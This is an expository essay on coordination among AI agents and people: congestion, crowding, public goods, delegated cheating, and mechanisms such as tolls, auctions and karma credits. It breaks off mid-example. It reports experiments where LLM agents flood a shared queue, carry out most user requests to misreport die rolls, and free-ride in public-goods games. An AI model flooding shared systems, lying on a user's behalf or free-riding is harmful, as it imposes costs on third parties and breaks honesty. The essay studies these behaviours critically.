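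Drivers as a whole may have gained even where these streets were worse off. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* models Los Angeles and finds that more use of the apps shortens the average trip but adds traffic in the cities beside the highways. Google simulated its own routing in Salt Lake City and found that it cut travel time by 6.5% (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*).

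The benefit of navigation apps may depend on how many drivers use them. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome and varied the share of drivers who followed an app. When every driver followed one, they used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence, 10–14% fewer in Rome and 4–7% fewer in Milan. In heavy traffic, Google Maps cut Milan's carbon dioxide emissions by about a fifth at full adoption. In Rome, it cut emissions most when 40% of drivers used it and raised them by 2.2% at high adoption.

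These simulated apps relied on typical traffic for the time of day, so they could not steer drivers away from jams the apps themselves had caused. Real apps use live traffic data, so the simulation may overstate the crowding.

In a later experiment on real traffic, Google switched a modified version of its routing on and off from day to day for six months in ten US cities. The modified version steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city when another route took about as long, which changed fewer than 2% of trips. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report that speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and 0.35% on all the roads affected.

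The gain is small, but it shows that choosing routes one driver at a time had missed some savings. Google could achieve them by sending users on alternative routes that were about as fast. In Pigou's example, by contrast, a company would have to send half its users down a road that takes twice as long, and might lose them to a competitor.

### Agents that react alike

Some jams come from shared wrong information rather than selfishness. Waze once wrongly told Israeli drivers at rush hour that Route 1, the main highway between Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, was closed. The Forward's *Waze Spawns Massive Israel Traffic Jam After (False) Warning Of Closed Highway* reports that they jammed the alternative road while the highway was open. Drivers with separate sources would have made separate mistakes, and most of those would have cancelled out.

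Language-model agents can crowd even when their information is correct. On the network without the link, Goodyear and colleagues' agents only needed to spread out across two identical routes. But when each agent's prompt included its full conversation from earlier rounds, the emptier route held only about 15% of the agents. If 15 drivers take one route and 3 take the other, the average cost is 340 instead of 300. That increase is two-thirds of the increase caused by adding the Braess link.

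In one history from the paper, 13 of the 18 agents took the lower route in the first round, 17 took the upper one in the second, and 14 took the lower one in the third. Nearly all the agents kept moving together to the route that had been less crowded in the previous round. Giving agents short summaries of past rounds raised the share on the emptier route to about 40%, and agents that saw only their own results switched less often.

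Agents that face the same choice repeatedly can solve the problem if they change course slowly. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 simulated commuters all took the same road on the first day, then spread out until both roads took equally long. The researchers had made these agents reluctant to change routes, which kept them from all switching at once. Most agents buying concert tickets cannot learn this way because they get only one chance.

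Anthropic asked 30 agents running on the same model to build a computer game, all starting at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave a branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive and could message each other to avoid overlap, but over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

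Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and run on different models. That variety reduces crowding only if the differences affect the choice being made. Ten thousand users with different jobs and tastes may still all want a table at 7:30 on Saturday. Using several companies' agents may not add much variety either. In Cornacchia and colleagues' study, the routes that different navigation services recommended overlapped by 76% on average, and mixing the services caused about as much crowding as using one.

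### A bar with room for 60

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur posed a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Suppose 100 people would enjoy going, but only if no more than 60 turn up. If they all use the same forecast and it predicts a quiet night, all 100 go. If it predicts a crowd, nobody goes. The forecast is wrong either way, and a more sophisticated one would also fail if everyone used it.

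Like the two cars at the bridge, people deciding whether to go to El Farol need to make different choices from one another. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this problem into what they called the minority game. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it as a game in which an odd number of players each choose one of two options, and those who chose the less popular option win.

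People can usefully share a rule that includes chance, though not a forecast. If each of 100 people goes with probability 0.6, attendance averages 60 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so it almost always falls between 50 and 70. This works only if people's random choices are independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives the variance of attendance as *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*], where *N* people each go with probability *p* and any two people's choices have correlation *ρ*. In the example above, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 4.9 to about 16, and nights with 45 or 75 people become common.

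Identical agents can therefore spread out well if each draws its own random number. Suppose 100 agents each want a table, and ten equally good restaurants have ten tables each. If every agent tries the first restaurant on the list, 90 users are turned away. If each agent picks at random, about 88 users get a table on the first attempt. No agent has a reason to avoid picking at random, since the restaurants are equally good. But the models in Aharon and colleagues' study tended to pick whichever option came first, so developers may have to build in the randomness.

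### Four agents and two places

Mori and Johnson tested language models in a small version of the El Farol game, with 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource. An agent scored 1 if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost 1. The agents knew the capacity, the size of the group and the recent demand, but they could not communicate.

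With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents tossing fair coins would overload it in 31.25%.

The coin toss is a demanding benchmark, because an agent that cares only about its own score would not stick to it. If the other three agents toss coins, requesting a unit wins half the time and holding back wins only 1 time in 8. In the equilibrium where all four agents request with the same probability, each requests a unit about 65% of the time, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate was close to 57%, so only the larger models did clearly worse than self-interested agents would.

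Similarity alone cannot account for the 72.5% overload rate either. An overload takes at least three requests, so demand must have averaged at least 0.725 × 3 = 2.175 requests, which is above capacity. The larger models made requests too often, whether or not they also made them at the same time.

There are reasons to doubt the figure itself. At that overload rate, the average agent must have added to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a category that averaged 21%. They also caution that the runs with large and small models differed in other ways, including the agents' instructions.

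Those instructions had a large effect. If three agents each requested the single unit at random one-third of the time, to match capacity, overloads would occur in 25.9% of rounds. Groups told to be cautious had overloads in 25% of rounds, while groups told to be optimistic had them in 89%. Groups told to do the opposite of what most people would do reached 70%, because all three agents were following the same contrary instruction. But caution has a disadvantage for the user. Across the experiments, the longest stretch without getting anything averaged 73.5 rounds for agents that seldom made requests.

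A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), tested groups of seven agents running on very small models, such as GPT-2. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, independent random requests caused the fewest overloads. Above that level, varied agents that learned from experience did better, almost eliminating overloads. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars should run identical, simple software if they share two chargers, but would benefit from different models that learn if they share five.

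When there was only one unit of the resource, some agents won 84% of rounds even though the system overloaded 92% of the time. The winners in an overloaded round are the agents that held back, so most of these wins brought them none of the resource and don't show that a few agents prospered at the others' expense.

### Flooding the queue

When sending a request takes almost no effort, an agent can also try to get ahead of the others by asking more often. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

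Each agent had a reason to send so many requests. Suppose ten agents want the next free slot and the system picks one of their requests at random. If each agent sends one request a second, each has a 10% chance. If one agent sends 30 a second while the others still send one, its chance rises to 30/39, or 77%. If all ten send 30 a second, each agent's chance is 10% again, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

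Computer networks have long dealt with a similar problem by having each device wait a random time after a clash before trying again, and longer after each further clash. A personal agent could do the same, but its user would lose out to people whose agents kept asking without waiting. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on shared practices, and notes that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivation.

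Public websites already face floods of this kind. When Ticketmaster opened an advance sale for Taylor Swift's tour in November 2022, it counted 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak, and blamed both bots and fans without access codes. Personal agents had no part in it, since OpenClaw appeared three years later. Blocking resale bots leaves more tickets for people who want to attend, but a personal agent acts for one of those people, who will just return to the website if the agent is blocked.

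Job applications are closer to the personal-agent case because each has a real applicant behind it. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier, and that AI tools had contributed. The figure does not separate applications that AI tools sent from those that people wrote with their help.

Even honest job applications can leave everyone worse off. If 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each applies for ten, each employer receives 100 applications on average. If their agents apply for every job, each employer receives 1,000, but still only 100 people are hired. Nobody can safely go back to applying for ten, because they would not be considered for the other 90 jobs.

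### Sharing plans before the rush

Agents might avoid a crowd if they could tell that one was forming. Chopra (2025), in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, imagines two million agents trying to buy Taylor Swift tickets the moment they go on sale. If agents passed on early hints that other groups were moving from the Friday show to the Tuesday one, a user's agent could suggest Tuesday before the Friday rush became obvious. Chopra uses this hypothetical example to argue for a system called the Ripple Effect Protocol.

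In the *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), each agent sends its neighbours its current decision and a "sensitivity" every round, meaning how that decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a shop's agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities into a few shared numbers, such as a target stock level, and each agent uses these in its next decision. If the whole group needs a single answer, the protocol takes the median.

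They compared this with agents that sent each other only their decisions and reasons:

- **Supply chain:** Four firms passed orders up a chain, and customer demand suddenly doubled. The protocol cut total costs from $7,300 to $4,251.
- **Film outing:** Twenty agents had to agree on a time and price. With the protocol, 70–75% supported one plan, compared with at most 35% without it.
- **Fishing:** Twelve companies shared a fishing ground. The protocol kept the stock above a critical level for two seasons longer but did not prevent its collapse.

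The paper's main claim is a 41–100% improvement, but the coordination score rose by only 16% in the fishing test. The agents' interests conflict most in that test, as they would if their users wanted the same ticket. All three tests used one small model from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, with three to five trials per set-up.

None of the tests involved a rush for limited places, where a warning can move the crowd from one option to another. Suppose 100 agents plan to go on Friday, and Friday and Tuesday have 50 seats each. If every agent hears that Friday is too full and reacts in the same way, all 100 switch to Tuesday. Sensitivities would help if users differed in how much they minded changing days, because the most flexible could move first. Agents with similar users would still need to randomise, for instance by each switching with probability one half. If 200 people wanted the 100 seats, 100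 of them would go without even if their agents exchanged plans.

The protocol also depends on honest signals. An agent that wants a Friday seat could gain by exaggerating how many others are going that day, so that other agents choose Tuesday. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents cooperate and act in sync, and leave protection against false signals to later work.

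## Free-riding and rule-breaking on a user's behalf

An agent that exaggerates the Friday rush may get its user a seat, but it leaves everyone else with worse information. Agents can do similar harm by letting other people pay for something their users share, or by breaking a rule that others keep. In each case the agent is loyal to its user but harms other people.

### Four flats and a battery

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, imagine an apartment building where the tenants' agents share solar panels and a battery. Suppose it has four apartments, each tenant has $10, and each agent decides whether to put its tenant's money towards the battery. Every dollar paid in saves the building $1.60 on electricity, and the four apartments share the saving equally whether or not they paid.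 Economists call this a public-goods game.

If all four agents pay, the $40 becomes $64 and each user gets $16. If none pay, each user keeps $10. If three pay, their $30 becomes $48, or $12 for each user, and the user whose agent didn't pay has $22 because she also kept her $10.

| Number of other agents that pay | User's total if her agent pays | User's total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 | $10 |
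| 1 | $8 | $14 |
| 2 | $12 | $18 |
| 3 | $16 | $22 |

Paying always leaves the user $6 worse off, because each dollar returns only 40 cents to her and $1.20 to her neighbours. An agent that counts only its own user's money will never pay, and four such agents leave everyone with $10 instead of $16. As with Ana and Ben's restaurant tables, paying makes sense only if the agent values a neighbour's dollar more than half as much as its own user's.

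Now suppose the building charges everyone according to how much electricity they use, but relies on their agents to report the amount. An agent can still free-ride by reporting too little, but it has to lie to do so.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how willing people are to have a machine lie for them. They showed 597 people ten die rolls and paid them 1 cent per point reported, so a reported six earned 6 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

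| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the false reporting to the program without writing a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", which they could hardly avoid recognising as a lie.

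The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, and only the one for full accuracy counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as users of Muse or Dots do. About a quarter said their instructions asked for some cheating, and participants asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. Human agents carried out only 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in a task where participants declared income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

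Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's products. But a human assistant's reluctance limits what a user can get done, and software has such a limit only if a developer adds one. In these experiments, the most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of each user's prompt that explicitly banned misreporting the die rolls. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective, and developers cannot write a specific ban for every task in advance.

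### Cooperating through a machine

Other experiments found that people became more considerate when they acted through machines. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied a social dilemma about air conditioning. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 participants in the first experiment played in groups of four and decided whether to run the air conditioner in a stopped car. Leaving it off saved energy, which was better for the group. Half the participants decided on the spot, and the others programmed the car beforehand.

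People who programmed the car were more likely to leave the air conditioner off. The result held in later experiments, including one that let people change their minds at any time. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports 1,225 volunteers in total.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose what they have left. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five ready-made agents, 13 of 15 groups did, and when they set up an agent themselves, 7 of 8 did.

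With so few groups, chance could easily explain the difference. The participants' choices are better evidence that they were willing to cooperate, since only about 8% of those who set up their own agent made one that never paid. But the players' final payoffs were more unequal when agents played for them. Of the 16 groups made up of three people and three agents, 11 reached the target, which was no better than the result for groups of only people.

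Cooperating in this game can also be in a player's own interest. If the group needs exactly 20 more to reach its target, a player who pays that fair share keeps the other 20 for certain, while one who pays nothing causes the group to miss the target and keeps 4 on average. The air-conditioning experiment is therefore a better test of whether programming a machine makes people less selfish.

### How both results can be true

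Delegation takes people out of the moment of decision, when they feel both temptation and guilt. In a hot car, the temptation is immediate comfort, and Pacific Standard reports that the follow-up experiments pointed to a weaker focus on short-term rewards. In the die-roll task, a false report earns the same few cents whether the participant or a machine makes it, but delegating may spare the participant some of the discomfort of lying. This explanation fits both sets of results, though neither team tested it directly on the other's task.

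Part of the benefit seems to come from planning ahead, even without a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by de Melo in which people who listed their choices for every situation in advance, with no mention of programming an agent, were just as fair as people who programmed one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a version of the pool game in which people could revise their agents' programs but still seemed to react less to a bad first round than people who played directly.

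The form of the instructions matters too. Participants who programmed the air conditioner chose exactly what the car would do, so they couldn't pretend not to know. In the die-roll task, the closest equivalent was writing a rule for each roll. Participants who did this were far more honest than those who used the dial, but less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves. Precise instructions can limit the harm from delegation, but they don't always make people behave better than they would without delegating.

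Seeing the consequences may also help. In the pool game, participants watched every contribution and shared the loss if their group failed. People who misreported die rolls took a few cents from researchers they would probably never meet. But participants in the tax task knew that cheating would take money from the Red Cross, which they strongly supported, and they still told machine agents to declare only 83% of their income on average. None of these experiments varied only what participants could see, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

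Bargaining results are mixed for similar reasons. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies in which people made fairer decisions when they acted through an agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite other negotiation studies in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person.

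A typical request to a personal agent, such as "get me on an earlier flight", is more like the dial than the written rules because it sets a goal and leaves the method open. The user may never learn who lost a seat. If the airline gives priority to medical cases, an agent could ask whether the user has a medical reason before claiming one. A user without one would then have to lie knowingly to get priority, which most people in the die-roll task were unwilling to do.

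### Do the models free-ride?

Users don't always tell an agent how to treat other people, so the underlying model's own tendencies matter. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds, with contributions multiplied by 1.6, as in the battery example. The agents could also choose to join a group with rewards and penalties. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. Four models without such reasoning never did. (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted any contribution of a quarter or less as free-riding.)

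Those models are now old, and even then free-riding did not always increase with more reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, never at the middle one and 30% of the time at the highest. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet adjusted their cooperation to their partner's play more than models without reasoning did.

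Many newer models stay generous longer than people do. In public-goods experiments, people usually start out fairly generous and contribute less over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared eleven models with this pattern. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less.

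Seeing past interactions can make a model less cooperative, which matters for personal agents that keep records between sessions. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated in a public-goods game when it saw no past rounds, but only about 70% of the time when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 almost always cooperated in both cases.

Agents can take too much from a shared resource as well as contribute too little to one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that in GovSim, a 2024 simulation of the first problem, smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions.

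### GT-HarmBench

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented high-stakes scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a database of AI risks and fitted each to one of six simple two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Each model played both sides, with no communication between them, and the two sides reached the best total outcome in 61% of cases.

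In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with GPT-5.2 at 59% and Gemini 3 Pro at 9%. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

Prisoner's dilemmas account for a little under half of the failures behind the 39% rate, and many of the others happened in games where both sides would gain from coordinating, so the rate is not a measure of selfishness. In scenarios like Rita and Robert's choice of restaurant, the models matched 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

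How Cobben and colleagues presented a dilemma also had a large effect on the models' choices. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Adding payoff numbers to the stories also reduced cooperation for several models. Shopping and bargaining usually involve numbers, so a personal agent may be less considerate in those tasks than when discussing ethics.

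Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models. The best was a trusted mediator that privately advised both sides, roughly as the traffic light did for Maya and Leo. It raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In games of chicken, however, messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. When a message or contract indicated that the other side would swerve, the model often drove straight on.

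These scenarios mostly concern governments, companies and other institutions, and the newest models tested date from late 2025. The results show that models can differ greatly in the same dilemma, but not how Muse or a Dot would behave when booking a table.

### Newer models and a shared pool

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on the same pool game that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used, but varied the chance that players lose everything if the group misses its target. If every player pays the fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays and the chance of loss is *p*, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore gains from reaching the target only when *p* is above one half.

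Most of the models paid about the fair share whether the risk was 10% or 90%. When there was no risk, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other four models still paid, which was a waste.

The agents wasted much less when told that only their own final cash payoff mattered. With no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 18 units to 0.3. At a 90% risk, it still paid about 20, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Luna. Telling agents to be more self-interested can therefore leave cooperation intact when the user also gains from it, but in the battery example the user has no such reason to pay.

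The models also paid less when they could rely on others to pay. Luna paid only 10.5 units when it was alongside five agents running on Grok 4.20, which paid far more than necessary.

One unreliable agent could ruin the result for a whole group. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, whether or not the pool was still short of the target. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen's user would lose along with everyone else, so this looks more like a mistake than successful free-riding.

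Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested what agents do when they must give up points to help another. An agent could earn 0.35 points for its own work, or give those up, plus a fee, to reveal a danger facing another agent. Helping produced a shared benefit of 1 point. With a fee of 0.10, for example, an agent that helped gave up 0.45 points in total, so the group always gained but the agent gained only if its share of the benefit was above 45%.

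GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when it would gain 0.05 points overall by helping, and never helped when it would lose 0.05. When helping meant a loss, Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46% of the time and Claude Fable 5 98% of the time. All three models understood the payoffs perfectly when asked, so misunderstanding does not explain the difference.

But Fable 5 was far less helpful in a longer version of the game, where the agents also had to pass on the warning and act on it. It investigated the danger to the other agent 56% of the time when this was free, but only 6% when the fee was 0.15. So a high score in one version of a dilemma is weak evidence that an agent will be considerate in another.

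### Loyalty and its limits

Lawyers have long argued about how far loyalty to a client should go. Henry Brougham, defending Queen Caroline in 1820, told the House of Lords that an advocate knows only one person in the world, the client. A personal agent built on this principle would pursue its user's interests by every lawful means and leave other people to look after their own.

The best argument for such an agent starts with the user's need to trust it. Nadia has to tell her agent the lowest price she would take for her bike, which would be unwise if the agent might decide that Omar needs the money more. Her agent also knows very little about Omar, and Project Swap's agents often misjudged even their own users' taste in books. Lawmakers can weigh different people's interests openly and change a bad rule, whereas a company that trains millions of agents to be considerate makes many of those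 judgements in private.

One agent's restraint may also do little good. If only one of the four agents pays for the battery, its user ends up with $4 and each neighbour with $14. People who favour the advocate's role can reasonably say that the building should change its rules so that everyone pays.

Critics of the lawyers' principle, such as the philosopher David Luban, accept it more readily in criminal trials, where the defendant faces the power of the state, than in disputes between private parties. A court also has a judge and an advocate for the other side, while the courier in Bengaluru whose phone rang every minute had neither.

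Obeying the law is a weak substitute for consideration for others, because laws were written for people and don't need to forbid everything that effort, embarrassment and guilt already discourage. Holding three restaurant tables is usually legal, for example, but few people used to bother. If agents remove those restraints and obey only the law, other people lose an unwritten protection against this kind of behavior.

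An agent that pursues only money may be disloyal to its user, since serving users well can include respecting their scruples. Nearly everyone who reported their own die rolls was honest, so an agent that lied for them would be doing something they had chosen not to do. The Project Deal employee who asked for a nice agent also wanted more than a good price.

Some users want a dishonest agent. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its record in a die-roll task, participants preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A developer that makes its agents more honest could lose customers.

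Users might still want a common rule, because choosing an agent is itself a dilemma, as it was for Ana and Ben. A tenant would do better for herself with an agent that doesn't pay, but if she were choosing one kind of agent for the whole building, she would pick one that does. Most of the agents in a setting therefore have to consider other people's interests, whether because of developers' written rules on third parties or because of penalties for not paying.

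Supporters of the advocate's role could also accept such rules, so the disagreement is about what an agent should do before they exist. In the bike sale, one-sided loyalty seems acceptable because Omar has his own agent. That loyalty would not justify lying to him, since even American lawyers' professional rules forbid knowingly making false statements of material fact to third parties.

The argument for an agent acting as its user's advocate is weakest when the agent's action is lawful but burdens someone who has no agent and no easy way to object. In such a case, the agent could start by doing what its user would probably have done in person, and need not work out what is best for everyone.

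## Tolls, auctions and credits for sharing scarce capacity

An agent that considers only its own user's interests can still treat other people well if that user has to pay for the trouble the agent causes them. Tolls, auctions and credit systems all rely on this idea. They change which choice is best for the user, without trying to make the agent considerate.

### A toll worth half a minute

The selfish agents leaving the stadium by the narrow road wasted 250 minutes in total because each ignored the delay its car caused the others. At the best split, with 500 cars on each road, each car on the narrow road delays the others by a total of half a minute. Suppose the narrow road's owner charges each car an amount that its passenger values as much as half a minute. If *x* cars use that road, the travel time and charge together are equivalent to *x*/1000 + 1/2 minutes for each passenger. The wide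 road still takes 1 minute, so the two are equal when *x* is 500. For a passenger who switched from the wide road to the narrow one, the total would be slightly more than 1 minute, so the best split is now a Nash equilibrium.

The owner has to know how delays grow with traffic and roughly what people's time is worth, but small errors do little harm. A charge of only 0.3 minutes would put 700 cars on the narrow road, for a total travel time of 790 minutes. That still saves 210 of the possible 250 minutes.

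With the toll included, each passenger is no better off than in the original jam. The gain is the money collected, which is worth 500 × 1/2 = 250 minutes. If the owner shares it equally among all 1,000 passengers, each one's travel time plus toll, minus the refund, falls to 45 seconds. The refund must not depend on which road a passenger took, or it would cancel the toll.

This assumes that everyone puts the same price on a minute. Suppose the toll is 10 cents and half the passengers would pay more than 20 cents to save a minute. Those passengers take the narrow road, some because they are in a hurry and others because they are rich. Refunding 5 cents to every passenger would leave even those on the wide road slightly better off than before the toll, but the same people would get the fast road every day. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) attribute low public enthusiasm for road pricing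 to such worries about fair access in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*. Giving everyone an equal number of tradable credits would not fully solve this, because wealthy people could buy more.

Even with a toll, similar agents that all react to yesterday's traffic, as Goodyear and colleagues' agents did, can all pick the same road.

### Bidding for one slot

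Priya, Tom and Ingrid are in three automated cars that reach a junction together, and only one car can take the next slot. Going first is worth 6 cents to Priya, 4 to Tom and 1 to Ingrid. If the junction's operator asked how urgent each trip was, each person's agent would exaggerate. If the highest bidder won and paid its own bid, Priya's agent would want to bid just over 4 cents and would have to guess how much Tom's agent would bid.

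In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid honestly, Priya goes first and gains 2 after paying 4, the slot's value to Tom, whom she displaced.

Priya's bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. Any bid above 4 would win her the slot at the same price, and a bid below 4 would lose her a slot worth more to her than that price. Tom's agent could win only by bidding more than 6, and Tom would then pay 6 for something worth 4 to him. Each agent therefore does best by bidding honestly whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids.

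This result depends on several conditions:

- The agent knows what the slot is worth to its user. If Ingrid's agent wrongly thinks it is worth 8, she wins, pays 6 and ends up 5 worse off.
- The operator follows the rules. An operator that has seen Priya's bid could invent a rival bid of 5.9.
- The bidders don't collude. If Tom's agent agrees to bid nothing, Priya pays 1 instead of 4 and can give him part of the saving.
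- The auction stands alone, so that a bid today doesn't affect what happens tomorrow.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the auction gives the slot to whoever would pay the most, so Priya may get it over Tom, who is in a greater hurry but has less money.

*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) lists several earlier proposals for auctions at junctions. In one, cars further back in a lane can add to the bid of the car at the front. Everyone in the lane benefits if that car wins, so each agent has a reason to let the others pay, as with the shared battery.

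### Two slots and a false name

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends the second-price auction to more complicated choices. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each party for the loss that its presence causes the others.

Suppose the operator sells the next two slots together. A bus needs both, and they are worth 10 to its passengers. A delivery firm also wants both, for two vans, and values the pair at 6. If both bid honestly, the bus gets the slots and pays 6.

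Now suppose the firm's agent pretends to be two unrelated bidders, each offering 10 for a single slot. Their combined bid of 20 beats the bus. To set the first false bidder's payment, the operator works out how much value everyone else would get without it. They would get 10, whether the bus or the second false bidder won. They still get 10 when the first takes part, because the second wins its slot. The first therefore seems to have taken nothing from the others and pays nothing, and neither does the second. The firm gets both slots free, although they were worth more to the bus.

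Two separate firms could do the same by agreement. False names don't help a buyer when there is only one slot, because an extra bid can only raise the price. With several slots, the operator needs a way to verify who is behind each bid.

### Points for choosing a meeting time

In *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) foresaw that a person's software agent would have to deal with other people's agents to set up a meeting. *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves idea to this task. It describes ordinary scheduling as a game of chicken, in which each person gains by blocking every time except their favourite and relying on the others to be flexible.

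In their system, users assign points to the possible times, and the time with the most points wins. Here is one of their examples, with Priya, Tom and Ingrid as the users:

| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priya** | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| **Tom** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Ingrid** | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 7 | 8 | 5 |

They meet at midday. Without Priya, the evening would have beaten midday by 5 points to 4, so she loses 1 point for changing the result. Without Tom, the morning would have won with 7 points, and midday is worth only 4 to the other two, so he loses 3. Ingrid's points didn't change the result, so she keeps all of hers.

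Priya gains 4 − 1 = 3. If her agent hid that midday also suits her, the meeting would move to the morning, which is worth 7 to her. But she would lose 5 points, because the other two would get nothing instead of 5, so her gain would fall to 2.

Collusion defeats this system too. If two users each put 20 points on the morning, the morning may win by so much that removing either user's points wouldn't change the result, so neither pays anything.

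Ephrati and colleagues designed the system for a single organisation, which can see every calendar, require people to attend and stop them from trading points. If the calendars were hidden, an agent could block an inconvenient time without spending points by inventing another appointment. In a more private version, an agent that says its user is busy must show a digitally signed receipt for a meeting that the system has already booked. An agent then does best by being honest about its user's free times only if the other agents are honest too. A university could impose such a system on Professor Alvarez and the teaching assistants, but their agents would have no receipts for outside commitments such as dentist's appointments.

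The calculation also assumes that losing a point is as bad as losing a point's worth of convenience. If points are useful only for choosing later meetings, the agent has to estimate how much it will need them then, and the number it should report depends on that estimate as well as on how convenient each time is today.

### Giving way now, going first later

Karma systems are built around this choice between present and future. Each user has credits that nobody can buy with money. In the version that Censi and colleagues designed for junctions, when two cars meet, the higher bidder goes first and its user gives the credits bid to the other user, who can use them to bid for priority later.

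Suppose Priya, Tom and Ingrid start with 9 credits each and meet in pairs. An agent bids 4 credits if its user is in a hurry and 1 if not.

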